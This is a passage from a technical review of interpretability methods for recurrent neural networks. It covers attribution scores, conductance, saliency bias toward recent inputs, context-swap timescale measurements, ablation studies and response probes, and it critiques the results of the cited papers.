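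They also worked out what the rule does over many steps in a simplified LSTM whose candidate depends only on the current input. The relevance of a stored value is its size times the product of all later forget gates, times a factor that is the same for every step. Relevance therefore fades at the same rate as the value, so a low score for an early input is correct if the network has forgotten it.

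Murdoch and colleagues introduced the fifth method, contextual decomposition, in 2018, and it is specific to LSTMs. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the researcher picks a word or phrase and runs the LSTM with its state split into two vectors, one for the phrase's contribution and one for everything else. Sigmoid and tanh functions mix the two contributions, so the method replaces these functions with linear approximations that can be split. The phrase's score is its final vector multiplied by the output weights.

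Gradients and LRP score a whole sequence with one forward and one backward pass. Occlusion and contextual decomposition need a separate forward pass for each word, so their computation grows with the square of the sequence length.

### Conductance extends the scores to hidden units

All of these scores can rank inputs, but a researcher may want to know which hidden units carried the prediction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed a measure called conductance for this purpose. It builds on integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as all zeros, to its actual value x and adds up the gradients along the way. The conductance of a unit h is the part of this total that flows through h:

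```
Cond(h) = Σ_i ( x_i − x′_i ) · ∫ ( ∂f/∂h ) · ( ∂h/∂x_i ) dα

with derivatives taken at x′ + α( x − x′ ), for α from 0 to 1
```

The integral multiplies the unit's response by the output's sensitivity to that response, as in the two-unit network, but does so along the whole path from the baseline.

A gate can have a low conductance and still be needed. In the three-step cell, with a baseline of zeros, the forget gate has a conductance of 0.30, but forcing it to 0 would lower the output by 1.96, more than six times as much. The conductance is lower because the gate is already at 0.5 at the baseline, and conductance includes only the effect of opening it further. Most of that opening also happens early on the path, while the stored value is still small.

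Within a single hidden layer of a feed-forward network, the conductances add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. The products of each unit's activation and gradient do not necessarily add up to it. If a unit equals 2x and feeds a function that levels off at 1, its gradient at x = 1 is zero, so the product is also zero, although the unit produced the whole output. Its conductance is 1, because the path from the baseline to x includes the part where the function is still rising.

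Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 images by disabling filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern at different places. The loss from disabling a filter had a correlation of 0.79 with its conductance, 0.07 with its activation, and 0.92 with its activation times gradient. They called this comparison artificially favourable to activation times gradient, because disabling one filter is much like taking a discrete gradient. When they disabled filters starting with the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 filters.

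The language test used a convolutional sentiment classifier with 256 filters, and the correlation with conductance was 0.88. Each filter covered windows of three to six words, and only its largest value went on to the next layer. No hidden state passed from one word to the next, so the test is not evidence about recurrent networks.

Adding conductances across time steps can also count the same change more than once. A change that stays in one memory cell for fifty steps passes through fifty copies of the same unit, so it would be counted fifty times. The scores add up correctly only over a set of units that every path from input to output crosses exactly once, such as the whole hidden state at the last step.

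### Addition and subtraction with one memory cell

Arras and colleagues tested the scores on a variant of the adding problem. Each step presents one number, and the two relevant numbers appear in a different input channel from the irrelevant ones, so no markers are needed. The network must output either the sum of the two relevant numbers or the first minus the second. The correct attribution for the first relevant number's step is therefore that number. For the second's step, it is the number itself in addition and its negative in subtraction. Every other step should get zero.

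They trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with one hidden unit and 17 parameters. Training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and test sequences had 13 or 14. All the networks learned the arithmetic almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001, so a wrong score had to come from the attribution method rather than a failure to learn the task.

| Method | Addition: correlation with first and second number | Addition: share of score on the two steps | Subtraction: correlation with first and second number | Subtraction: share of score on the two steps |
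|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| LRP, signal only | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.95% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |

Gradient times input and the signal-only version of LRP recovered the right answer for both addition and subtraction. Occlusion and contextual decomposition did so only for addition. Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers, so the network has to store which number came first, and it does this through its gates.

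Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training and behaved unpredictably when one was missing. This cannot be the whole explanation, because three quarters of the occlusion score went to irrelevant steps, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. Blanking an irrelevant step does, however, create a step with zeros in both channels, which never occurred in training. They suspect that saturated gates make the linear approximation in contextual decomposition inaccurate. They did not test either explanation separately.

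Gradient times input had an advantage in this test because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers. For a linear function without a constant term, the derivative times the input is exactly the input's contribution. Arras and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that the signal-only rule gave worse results on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that these networks also stored the numbers in their gates, where the rule assigns no relevance.

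A second experiment in that work shows this weakness. An agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a modified LSTM, with an input gate but no forget or output gate, to predict the final reward. In the trained network, the moneybag opened the input gate, and the network then began counting coins. The signal-only rule assigned no relevance to the moneybag, even though no coin counted without it. The rules that split relevance equally or proportionally between gate and signal did detect the moneybag, although both had failed on arithmetic. The right rule depends on whether the gate only lets information through or carries information itself, which a researcher usually does not know in advance.

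### Deleting words from movie reviews

Real text has no known correct attribution scores, so researchers often delete the highest-scoring words and measure how much the prediction worsens. Arras and colleagues did this with a bidirectional LSTM, in which one LSTM processes the sentence forward and another processes it backward. The model classified movie-review sentences into five grades of sentiment with 46.3% accuracy.

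One test removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the word that had the highest attribution score, and measured the loss of accuracy. The results are on a scale where 0 is the loss from removing random words and 100 is the loss from removing words ranked by a version of occlusion that measures the change in the predicted probability. Signal-only LRP reached 97, contextual decomposition 92, gradient times input 66, and the plain gradient 35.

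Contextual decomposition therefore did well on the reviews after failing at subtraction, while gradient times input did well at subtraction but poorly on the reviews. The deletion test checks only whether a method ranks the most influential words near the top, whereas the arithmetic test also checks the size and sign of each score. Deletion also favours occlusion, because occlusion performs nearly the same operation.

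The sign of an attribution score matters when the network is wrong. Arras and colleagues took misclassified sentences and removed the lowest-scoring words first, hoping to delete the words that had misled the network. LRP scored 49 on the same scale, but the plain gradient scored −18, worse than random. The gradient score is squared and so never negative, which means its lowest values go to words that hardly matter, such as "of" and "that", rather than to words that count against the correct class.

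Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used deletion to compare architectures. They trained a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on the same kind of reviews, with accuracies of 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6%. For each word, they averaged the relative increase in the network's loss over all test examples that contained it:

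```
importance = average of ( loss without word − loss with word ) / loss with word

loss = −log( probability of the correct label )
```

(The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign from its tables. This version matches the tables.)

| Erased word | Plain network | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 0.74 | 5.59 | 9.46 |
| worst | 0.97 | 4.70 | 7.74 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.36 | 3.73 |
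| hated | 4.34 | 3.51 | 6.56 |
| love | 1.00 | 1.79 | 1.68 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional LSTM is the most sensitive to sentiment words and the plain network the least, presumably because gates help a network focus on them. But the plain network depended more on "hated" than the LSTM did, and the LSTM depended slightly more on "love" than the bidirectional LSTM did.

The measure may account for part of the pattern, because it divides by the network's own loss. Suppose that erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90 in one network and from 0.60 to 0.51 in another. The probability drops by nine percentage points in both, but the word's importance score is about 9.5 in the first and 0.32 in the second. A more confident network therefore gets higher scores for the same drop in probability. This may help explain why "masterpiece" scored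 104 in the bidirectional LSTM and 3.3 in the plain network. To separate confidence from sensitivity, one would have to compare the changes in probability directly.

Importance can also be negative, but never below −1, since a loss cannot fall below zero. In the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", erasing "revelatory" gave a score of −0.90. The word sounds positive but the correct label is negative, so removing it helped the bidirectional LSTM. Many of the words with strongly negative scores similarly suggested the wrong label, so erasure is useful for finding out why a network makes mistakes.

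An input can also score highly even if the network could have learned the task without it. Li and colleagues erased single coordinates of the word vectors in feed-forward networks that labelled words with features such as their part of speech. With one set of vectors, coordinate 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, coordinate 26 became dominant. After they removed both, importance spread across most of the other coordinates, and performance did not drop.

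### Early inputs disappear from saliency maps

The concern with longer series is that attributions may favour recent steps. In 2019, Ismail and colleagues generated series of random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. They added 1 to the values in a rectangular block of features and steps for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. Only this block could help a network tell the two classes apart. It covered roughly the first 30 steps in the "earlier box" data, the middle 40 in the "middle box" data and the last 30 in the "latter box" data.

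The saliency map was the absolute gradient of the output with respect to every input value. It was compared with the absolute values of the series using weighted Jaccard similarity, which adds up the smaller of the two values at each position and divides by the sum of the larger ones. A perfect match scores 1 and a blank map scores 0.

| Network | Measure | Earlier box | Middle box | Latter box |
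|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Accuracy | 53.4% | 98.6% | 100% |
| | Similarity | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | Accuracy | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| | Similarity | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Similarity | 0.103 | 0.124 | 0.110 |

The blank map for the earlier block is weak evidence against saliency. The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, which is close to guessing with two classes, so the LSTM had barely learned to use the block and a faithful map should not highlight it. The same problem affects three other datasets, in which the block moved between samples or was split into three parts, because the LSTM's accuracy on them was between 49.1% and 52.2%.

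The middle box is the clearer case because the LSTM must have used the block to classify 98.6% of the series correctly, yet the similarity was still 0.000.

Even this result needs some care, because the similarity score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their location. A map with the right pattern but values one thousandth as large would score only 0.001 unless the researcher rescaled it first. A confident classifier often has small gradients everywhere, because its output probability hardly changes. The networks with max pooling give a reason to suspect this effect. They were almost perfectly accurate, but their similarity was near zero even for the latter box. Fading over time cannot explain this, because these networks passed on the largest value that each unit reached at any step, so an early input did not have to survive to the end of the series.

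A test on brain scans gave stronger evidence of a bias toward recent steps, because it ranked the inputs and did not depend on gradient size. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify which task a person was performing from recordings of activity across many brain regions. They then added a rest period to the end of each recording. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so it contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's top 10% by saliency came from the rest period.

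Removing those top-ranked inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Removing the inputs that a network with input-cell attention had ranked highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM was relying on inputs that its own saliency map had ranked too low. The map was a poor guide to which inputs had produced the prediction, but it might still have been correct about the effect of small changes, since a network can be very sensitive to late inputs that contain no information about the answer.

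### Two remedies that produce a different network

Ismail and colleagues proposed input-cell attention to give early inputs a more direct route to the output. At each step, the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far instead of only the current one:

```
A(t) = softmax( W2 tanh( W1 X(t)ᵀ ) )
M(t) = A(t) X(t)
```

X(t) contains the inputs up to step t, and each row of A(t) contains weights that sum to 1. The mixture M(t), averaged over its rows in the experiments, replaces x(t) in the LSTM equations. An input from step 5 can therefore re-enter the cell at step 100, and its gradient no longer has to pass through 95 forget gates.

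The similarity scores rose to between 0.103 and 0.124 on the three single-box datasets. With attention applied only at the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in an ordinary LSTM but eventually faded. When the box moved between samples, accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 100% for LSTMs with pooling or ordinary self-attention.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, kept the architecture and changed the training. At each training step, their procedure finds the inputs with the smallest gradients and replaces them with random values from the same range, which gives a masked input x̃. It then minimizes:

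```
loss = classification loss + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) )
```

The KL divergence measures how far apart the predictions for the original and masked inputs are. The extra term trains the network to ignore inputs that already have small gradients. In tests with boxes at three locations, the LSTM trained this way identified the informative inputs at every location, while an LSTM trained the usual way did better on later boxes than on earlier ones.

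A wider test in the same paper was less favourable. It used ten synthetic datasets and measured precision, the share of highly ranked inputs that are truly informative, relative to a random ranking, so a positive score is better than random. With the plain gradient, the LSTM scored −0.113 after ordinary training and −0.119 after guided training. With integrated gradients, its score improved from −0.083 to −0.024. On average, the LSTM's precision score remained below zero after guided training with all six saliency methods, although recall, the share of informative inputs that the ranking finds, improved with five of them. A temporal convolutional network, which has no recurrent state, reached 0.291 with integrated gradients after guided training.

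Both remedies also produce a different network, input-cell attention by changing the architecture and guided training by changing the weights. A clear map from either network explains that network's predictions, not those of the original LSTM. This is not a problem for someone who is still choosing a network and wants one that is easier to explain. But it does not help someone investigating why an LSTM already in use made a particular mistake, because the replacement may reach the same answer from different inputs.

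### Retraining as a test, and what newer benchmarks add

Deletion tests have a known flaw, which the arithmetic task also exposed. An altered input may look unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may drop because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. Retraining the network on altered inputs avoids this flaw. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses a test of this kind for time series. It blanks out all but the highest-ranked time points in both the training and test data, then retrains four different architectures on what remains. High accuracy shows that the selected points contain enough information to predict the answer, but not that the original network used them, because the retrained networks may have learned to use points that the original did not use.

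In 2021, Ismail and colleagues checked both approaches on handwritten digits, where the black background is a natural replacement for deleted pixels. Neither replacing pixels with the average pixel value nor replacing them and retraining gave results close to those from using black. They argue that deletion tests may be unreliable unless researchers know what an uninformative input looks like.

Recent work continues to test attributions on synthetic data, where the right answer is known. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package for evaluating time-series attributions against synthetic ground truth. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) uses synthetic data to investigate why an attribution's evaluation can depend on the class the network predicts.

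Some of the earlier findings are more likely than others to carry over to newer recurrent networks because they follow directly from the equations. A saturated gate always has a small gradient, occlusion always depends on the replacement value, and the signal-only rule always gives a gate zero relevance. The ranking of methods is less likely to carry over, because it comes from LSTMs with one memory cell or a few dozen, and even the signal-only rule did worse at arithmetic once the network had more cells.

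## Changing the input and recording how each unit and layer responds

Attribution methods start from one prediction and work backward. Researchers can also give a network two versions of an input, record every unit during both runs and compare the recordings. This comparison needs no gradients or attribution rules, and the two versions can differ by as much as a whole clause. It measures how much each unit responds to the change, but not how much that unit influences the output.

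### The same words after a different beginning

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, took this experiment from neuroscience, where it had served to compare people who followed the same stretch of a story after different openings. They applied it to the word-level LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units. The test material was 77 long sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*. Each has a first part of more than 10 words, then ", and", then a second part of more than 25 words. The method has five steps:

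1. Run the network on the original sentence and record each unit at every word of the second part.
2. Replace the first part with a passage from elsewhere in the novel and run the network again. Do this with 30 different passages.
3. At each word of the second part, take the absolute difference between the unit's activity in the original run and in the altered runs, and average it.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to these averages.
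5. Count the words until the curve has fallen halfway. This number is the unit's timescale.

The second part is identical in every run, so any difference there must come from the network's memory of the first part. The fitted curve is a logistic function:

```
Y(x) = L / ( 1 + e^( −k (x − x0) ) ) + d
```

Here x is the number of words from the start of the second part, L sets the height of the drop, k its steepness, x0 its midpoint and d the level at which the curve flattens out.

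In the two-unit network, unit 2's difference disappears at the first shared step, while unit 1's falls below half its initial size after seven. Rescaling unit 1 would change the size of its difference but not this timescale, so a unit that barely reacts can still have a long timescale.

The paper describes the recorded activity as the cell state in some places and as hidden-unit activation in others. If a unit's output gate is closed, its timescale could be long in the cell state and short in the hidden state.

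### An error in the printed formula

Chien and colleagues print this formula for the timescale, where Y(0) is the difference at the first shared word and Y(24) the difference at the twenty-fifth:

```
printed:     timescale = ⌈ Y⁻¹( ( Y(0) − Y(24) ) / 2 ) ⌉
midpoint:    timescale = ⌈ Y⁻¹( ( Y(0) + Y(24) ) / 2 ) ⌉
```

The point halfway down the drop is the average of the starting and ending values, so the formula needs a plus sign. The printed version gives the same threshold only if the curve ends at zero. For example, a unit that keeps 95% of its difference at each word starts at 1 and ends at 0.29. It passes the midpoint, 0.65, after 9 words and the printed threshold, 0.35, after 21. A unit that still has more than a third of its initial difference at the twenty-fifth word never reaches the printed threshold within the segment.

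The inverse function has a similar problem. The paper defines it as the largest whole number t for which Y(t) is below the threshold, but a falling curve stays below the threshold once it crosses it, so there is no largest t and the definition must mean the smallest. Both errors may be only in the notation. However, a figure caption calls the measure the width at half maximum, which suggests a third threshold of Y(0)/2 and would give the same unit a timescale of 14 words. The choice of threshold hardly matters for a unit whose difference soon disappears, but it could considerably change the timescales of the slowest units.

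### Most units forget within three words

Chien and colleagues measured timescales for 635 of the 650 units in the top layer. They left out one unit because it did not fit the curve. The other 14 either showed no difference while the contexts differed or showed a difference that grew once the shared words began. Excluding units whose difference grew leaves out any unit on which the earlier context acts with a delay.

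About 70% of the 635 units had timescales under 3 words, and about 13% had timescales over 7 words. The distribution was similar in the 1,024-unit top layer of a character-level LSTM, where more than 63% of units had timescales under 3 characters and fewer than 15% had timescales over 10. The slowest unit, though, took 50 characters to lose half of its difference.

The timescales of the word-level LSTM were fairly stable across tests. They correlated at 0.82 with timescales measured on Wikipedia sentences, and timescales measured with a break after the fifteenth word correlated at 0.83 with those measured with a break at ", and".

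However, long timescales did not reliably identify the units already known to matter. Both number units, 776 and 988, had timescales of about 3 words and ranked around 129th. Unit 1150, a "syntax unit" whose activity follows the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure, had a timescale of about 7 words and ranked 64th. Testing only the 100 slowest units would have found the syntax unit but missed both number units, even though removing unit 776 reduced the LSTM's performance to chance on some sentences. This is probably because a number unit needs to hold its value only from the subject to the verb, and the network has usually passed the verb by the time it reaches ", and".

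Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the first part instead of replacing them. Most units had similar timescales in both tests, although several, nearly all of them slow, had longer timescales when the first part was replaced with coherent text. The researchers conclude that most units mainly store which words occurred. But a unit that stored only which words occurred, and not their order, would show no difference between the original and the shuffled text. Similar timescales mean that the differences caused by shuffling and by replacement fade at a similar rate, not that they are equally large.

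### Higher layers respond for longer

To compare whole layers, Chien and colleagues correlated the cell states from the original and altered runs. The correlation was near zero while the contexts differed, and it rose when the shared words began. It rose more slowly in the second layer of the word-level LSTM than in the first, and most slowly in the third layer of the character-level LSTM.

Hermans and Schrauwen (2013), in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, found a similar order with a much smaller change, a single typo. They trained three networks of about 4.9 million parameters each to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. One had a single recurrent layer. The other two had five layers, but in one only the top layer fed the output, while in the other every layer did. After 100 characters, they replaced one character with a random one and tracked how the distance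 between each layer's hidden states with and without the typo changed over time. They divided this distance by its value at the typo and averaged the results over 50,000 sequences.

In the network where every layer fed the output, the typo's effect faded quickly in the bottom three layers and lasted longer only in the top two. In the network where only the top layer fed the output, the effect faded quickly in the bottom two layers, while the top three had almost the same, very long timescale. Hermans and Schrauwen attribute this to training, because they had built that network one layer at a time. Each middle layer had once been the top layer and had probably acquired its long memory then. A layer's timescale can therefore reflect how the network was trained as well as how deep the layer is.

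Training must have produced most of the differences between layers, because they were far smaller when Hermans and Schrauwen repeated the typo test on an untrained network. Stacking alone also tends to make upper layers slower, since each layer receives a signal that the layer below has already smoothed.

Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, show that the time constants of a layer's units need not determine how much context the layer responds to. Their network classifies sequences of 81 symbols in which three "letters" form a "word", three words a "sentence", and so on. They scrambled the sequences in blocks of various sizes, put the recorded responses back in the original order and compared them with the responses to the intact sequence. A layer's window is the block size at which the similarity falls to half its maximum.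 The windows grew exponentially with depth even though every layer had the same set of time constants. The network is feed-forward, with a built-in memory of past inputs, so the result is not direct evidence about recurrent networks.

Hermans and Schrauwen set one layer's contribution to zero at a time in a network where every layer fed the output. Predictions worsened most without the top layer's contribution. Removing the bottom layer's contribution did more damage than removing that of any of the slower layers between them, so a longer response did not necessarily make a layer more important. The network soon generated long strings of rare characters when it lost the bottom layer's contribution, while losing the top layer's left it producing word-length strings with familiar syllables but few real words.

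This test removed only a layer's direct contribution to the output. The layer still passed its state upward, so the middle layers may affect the output mainly through the layers above them. Hermans and Schrauwen also warn that the contributions may not be independent, because one layer's strong positive bias could offset another's negative one.

### How much earlier text affects predictions

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) changed the input in similar ways but measured the effect on predictions rather than on units. They used an LSTM language model and two standard text datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which rises as predictions get worse.

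| Change to the earlier text | Where it stops having much effect |
|---|---|
| Dropping everything beyond a given distance | about 150 tokens back on Penn Treebank, 250 on WikiText-2 |
| Shuffling or reversing 20 neighbouring tokens | about 20 tokens back |
| Shuffling or reversing all tokens beyond a given distance | about 50 tokens back |

The first row gives how much context the model needs for its perplexity to come within 1% of that with unlimited context. Beyond 50 tokens, word order had almost no effect, but replacing the distant words with random text from the training set still made predictions worse. The model apparently used distant text as a rough guide to the topic.

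How far back the model used context also depended on the word it was predicting. Determiners such as "the" needed only the last 10 tokens, frequent words about 50, and infrequent words more than 200. On Penn Treebank, dropping every noun, verb, adjective and adverb more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, while dropping the same number of random tokens raised it by 17%. Khandelwal and colleagues describe all of these losses as upper bounds, because they had not trained the model on altered text and doing so might have reduced them.

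A reach of about 200 tokens seems to conflict with another result from Chien and colleagues. They tested 100 pairs of consecutive sentences from the novel, with a full stop instead of ", and" between the two parts, and found that most units had a timescale near zero. Sentences in Khandelwal and colleagues' data average only 21 to 24 tokens, so their LSTM must have carried information past several full stops.

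The two studies used different LSTMs. The one that Chien and colleagues studied has a Wikipedia test set made up of unrelated sentences. If its training set had the same form, retaining information past a full stop would not have improved the network's predictions. Small differences spread over many units could also improve predictions even when each unit appears to have reset.

Hermans and Schrauwen saw a more selective reset in a network trained on continuous text. After an opening parenthesis, the top layer kept raising the score for a closing one, in one case for 296 characters, which is longer than the 250-character training sequences. A full stop inside the parentheses ended this effect, but the points in abbreviations such as "e.g." did not.

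A recent counterpart comes from Mamba, a state-space model in which each layer computes a step size from the current input. A larger step erases more of the old state and writes more of the new input. If a coordinate keeps 90% of its value at a step size of 1, it keeps only 35% at a step size of 10. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) recorded the step sizes in a 24-layer Mamba model as it read ten English stories. Many layers took larger steps at the start of a sentence than later in it. This is indirect evidence of a reset, because step sizes don't show how much of the previous sentence the state still contains. A context swap across a full stop would measure that directly.

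### Slow units and their connections to the gates

Chien and colleagues then asked whether slow units connect to the rest of the network differently from other units. They examined the weights from each unit of the word-level LSTM to the input and forget gates of the others (the matrices U_i and U_f in the LSTM equations). They called a weight strong if it lay more than five standard deviations from the average of the unit's outgoing weights, which gave 258 strong weights. Slower units tended to have more strong weights, with a correlation of 0.31, and the syntax unit had the most.

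To find a densely connected core, Chien and colleagues kept the 258 largest weights and repeatedly discarded units with too few connections to the remaining units. The strictest version of this test left nine units, each with at least five such connections. The researchers call these units controllers, and most of them have medium or long timescales.

Chien and colleagues also drew a map that places units with similar outgoing weights close together. The controllers lay at its edge, so their connections differed from those of other units and from one another's. Ten very slow units, which they call integrators, lay near the centre, with connections close to the average pattern.

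The names go further than the weights can, because even a large weight into a saturated gate may transmit almost nothing.

To test the two groups, the researchers ablated each one and measured the change in the probability of the correct next word over 100 batches of 1,000 words. They compared this with the change from ablating the same number of random units in the same layer. The table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means that ablating the group lowered the probability more than ablating random units did.

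| Words tested | Controllers | Integrators |
|---|---|---|
| All words | −4.85 | 2.50 |
| Last word of each sentence | 0.67 | −0.34 |

Controllers mattered more than random units overall, but less at the ends of sentences. Integrators, which have the longest timescales in the network, mattered less than random units overall. They mattered more only at the last word of a sentence, where the effect was small (p = 0.017). A standard correction for the four comparisons would require p < 0.0125, so there is only weak support for the claim that integrators help most when a sentence has built up a long context.

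The larger values of d may reflect small losses of probability, because d is measured in standard deviations and averages over 1,000 words vary little from batch to batch. The test also compares batches of text, so it does not show how much the damage varies from one random group of units to another. If the random group happened to contain an important unit, the integrators would seem unimportant by comparison.

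The connectivity result did not generalize well to other networks. In the character-level LSTM, the correlation between timescale and strong connections was 0.24, and no integrators appeared near the centre of the map. In a GRU with two layers of 650 units, the correlation was −0.10, and again no integrators appeared there. In an LSTM with 100 units per layer, the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, but some slow units lay near the centre.

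Chien and colleagues caution that the GRU and the small LSTM are imperfect comparisons with the original network. The GRU had a perplexity of 118 and the small LSTM 99, against 52 for the original. Weights are also distributed differently in a GRU, so a "strong" connection in it is not equivalent to one in an LSTM. The timescales replicated better, as both networks had a few slow units, many fast ones and a slower second layer. A GRU trained for only about 10 of its 30 epochs had fewer slow units, which suggests that slow units develop during training.

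### Step and sine-wave inputs

Researchers can feed simple test signals to a network that reads numbers, as engineers do with circuits, but text has no natural unit of change. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), Hasani, Amini and colleagues took single units out of trained LSTMs, each with its own input and recurrent weights, and fed them two signals, a step (0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second) and a sine wave.

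The step input gives two main measures for each unit: the output change, which is its final value minus its starting value, and the settling time, which is how long it takes to come within a 90% threshold of its final value. The sine wave gives the amplitude of the unit's response, its main frequency and its correlation with the input. Hasani and colleagues expected the network's decisions to depend most on the units with the largest output change, positive or negative, and those with the largest amplitude.

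A unit's response to a step input or a sine wave may not show how much it affects the output, because neither probe takes the readout weights into account. In the two-unit network, both units settle at the same value after a step input, despite their unequal effects on the output. With a sine wave that repeats every 10 time steps, unit 1 has an amplitude of 0.17 and unit 2 an amplitude of 1, but unit 1 contributes 0.84 to the output's swing and unit 2 only 0.1. Isolating a unit also stops other units from changing its gates, so it may behave differently inside the network.

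Hasani and colleagues checked the predictions by ablating every unit, one at a time, in 128-unit LSTMs trained on four tasks. The table gives the mean and spread of each response across units.

| Task | Output change after a step | Sine-wave amplitude | Damage from ablating single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel | −0.04 ± 0.58 | 0.73 ± 0.30 | Greater for units with large responses |
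| Atmospheric CO2 | 0.01 ± 0.12 | 0.27 ± 0.04 | Greater for units with large responses |
| S&P 500 share index | 0.02 ± 0.16 | 0.31 ± 0.05 | Greater mainly for units at the extremes |
| Protein structure | 0.08 ± 0.54 | 0.68 ± 0.22 | About the same for every unit |

The probes therefore worked on two tasks and partly on a third. In the protein network, the units responded very differently from one another, yet removing any one of them made no more difference than removing another. By Hasani and colleagues' own measurements, its step responses varied almost as much as those of the digit network and far more than those of the CO2 network. They nevertheless count the protein network as a success too, on the grounds that its units had similar responses and so should contribute equally.

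(The paper's text also calls the protein network the fastest of the four, while its table gives that network the longest average settling time.)

The strength of the match is hard to judge even where the probes worked. Hasani and colleagues plot the match but give no correlation coefficient, and they smooth the damage with a moving average over 23 units. Each point averages almost a fifth of the network, so the plots can show a trend but not whether the probes identify the most important unit. The amplitude also fell roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of units N increased, so it cannot be used to compare units from networks of different sizes.

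### Influence length in a learned code

In *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code*, Zhou, Devroye and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to Deepcode, a network that protects messages from noise. Deepcode sends each bit of a message over a noisy channel and uses the receiver's feedback to determine how much noise was added. A simple recurrent encoder with 50 tanh units then computes two extra bits, called parity bits, to help the receiver correct errors.

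The researchers changed one input to the encoder at step 5 and measured the average change in the parity bits at each later step. The influence length is the number of steps at which this change exceeds 5% of its largest value. It measures an input's effect on the output, so it is closer to the measurements of Khandelwal and colleagues than to a unit's timescale. The table shows the influence length for changes in the noise on a message bit.

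| Encoder | Change of 1 | Change of 3 | Change of 10 | Change of 100 or 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 2 steps | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 units | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 units, retrained | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 50 units, original | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The effects of larger changes lasted longer, up to 6 steps, so a derivative would not predict how long they last. Zhou and colleagues argue that a longer influence length helps with rare, very large noise, and that 7 units may be enough because they reach lengths similar to those of 50. But at the noise level in the table, a change of 1 is one standard deviation and a change of 10 practically never happens, so the lengths for changes of 1 to 3 are the ones relevant to ordinary operation.

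Zhou and colleagues also built simplified encoders with explicit formulas. Expanding one encoder from five units to seven, while keeping the decoder at five, lowered the bit error rate from about 7.6 to 0.64 per 100,000 bits. The new units lengthened the encoder's memory but also handled new combinations of noise, so the longer memory may not explain all of the improvement.

Two units in the five-unit encoder matter even though they hardly respond to typical inputs. One is nearly always at 1 and the other at −1, so their effects on the parity bits cancel. One of them moves only when unusually large noise follows a particular bit, which signals an error to the receiver. An average over typical inputs would show hardly any response in either unit. Yet setting one of them to zero would break the cancellation and shift the parity bits on every ordinary input. Fixing it at its average would leave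 the parity bits mostly unchanged on those inputs but remove the correction of rare errors.

Influence lengths and timescales are not directly comparable, even when both are counted in steps. A change that shrinks by 10% at every step has a timescale of 7 steps at the half-maximum threshold but an influence length of 29 steps at the 5% threshold. *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024) notes that definitions and measurements of timescales vary in neuroscience too, and that timescales alone do not reveal the mechanism behind them. For example, a long timescale in an LSTM could come from a forget gate near 1 or from units that keep re-exciting one another.

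### Connecting a response to the output

A unit that behaves identically in two runs cannot have carried the difference between their inputs to the output. If the unit does respond differently, the recordings alone are not enough to tell whether the rest of the network uses the change in its activity.

Hermans and Schrauwen also measured how each layer's response to a changed input affects the predictions, using the network where every layer feeds the output. They replaced the first 100 characters of a text with a passage from elsewhere, switched back to the original text and recorded the hidden states. They then computed the output from one layer's altered state and the other layers' unaltered states, and measured how much worse the predictions became. The result depends on both the layer's response and the weights that carry it to the output.

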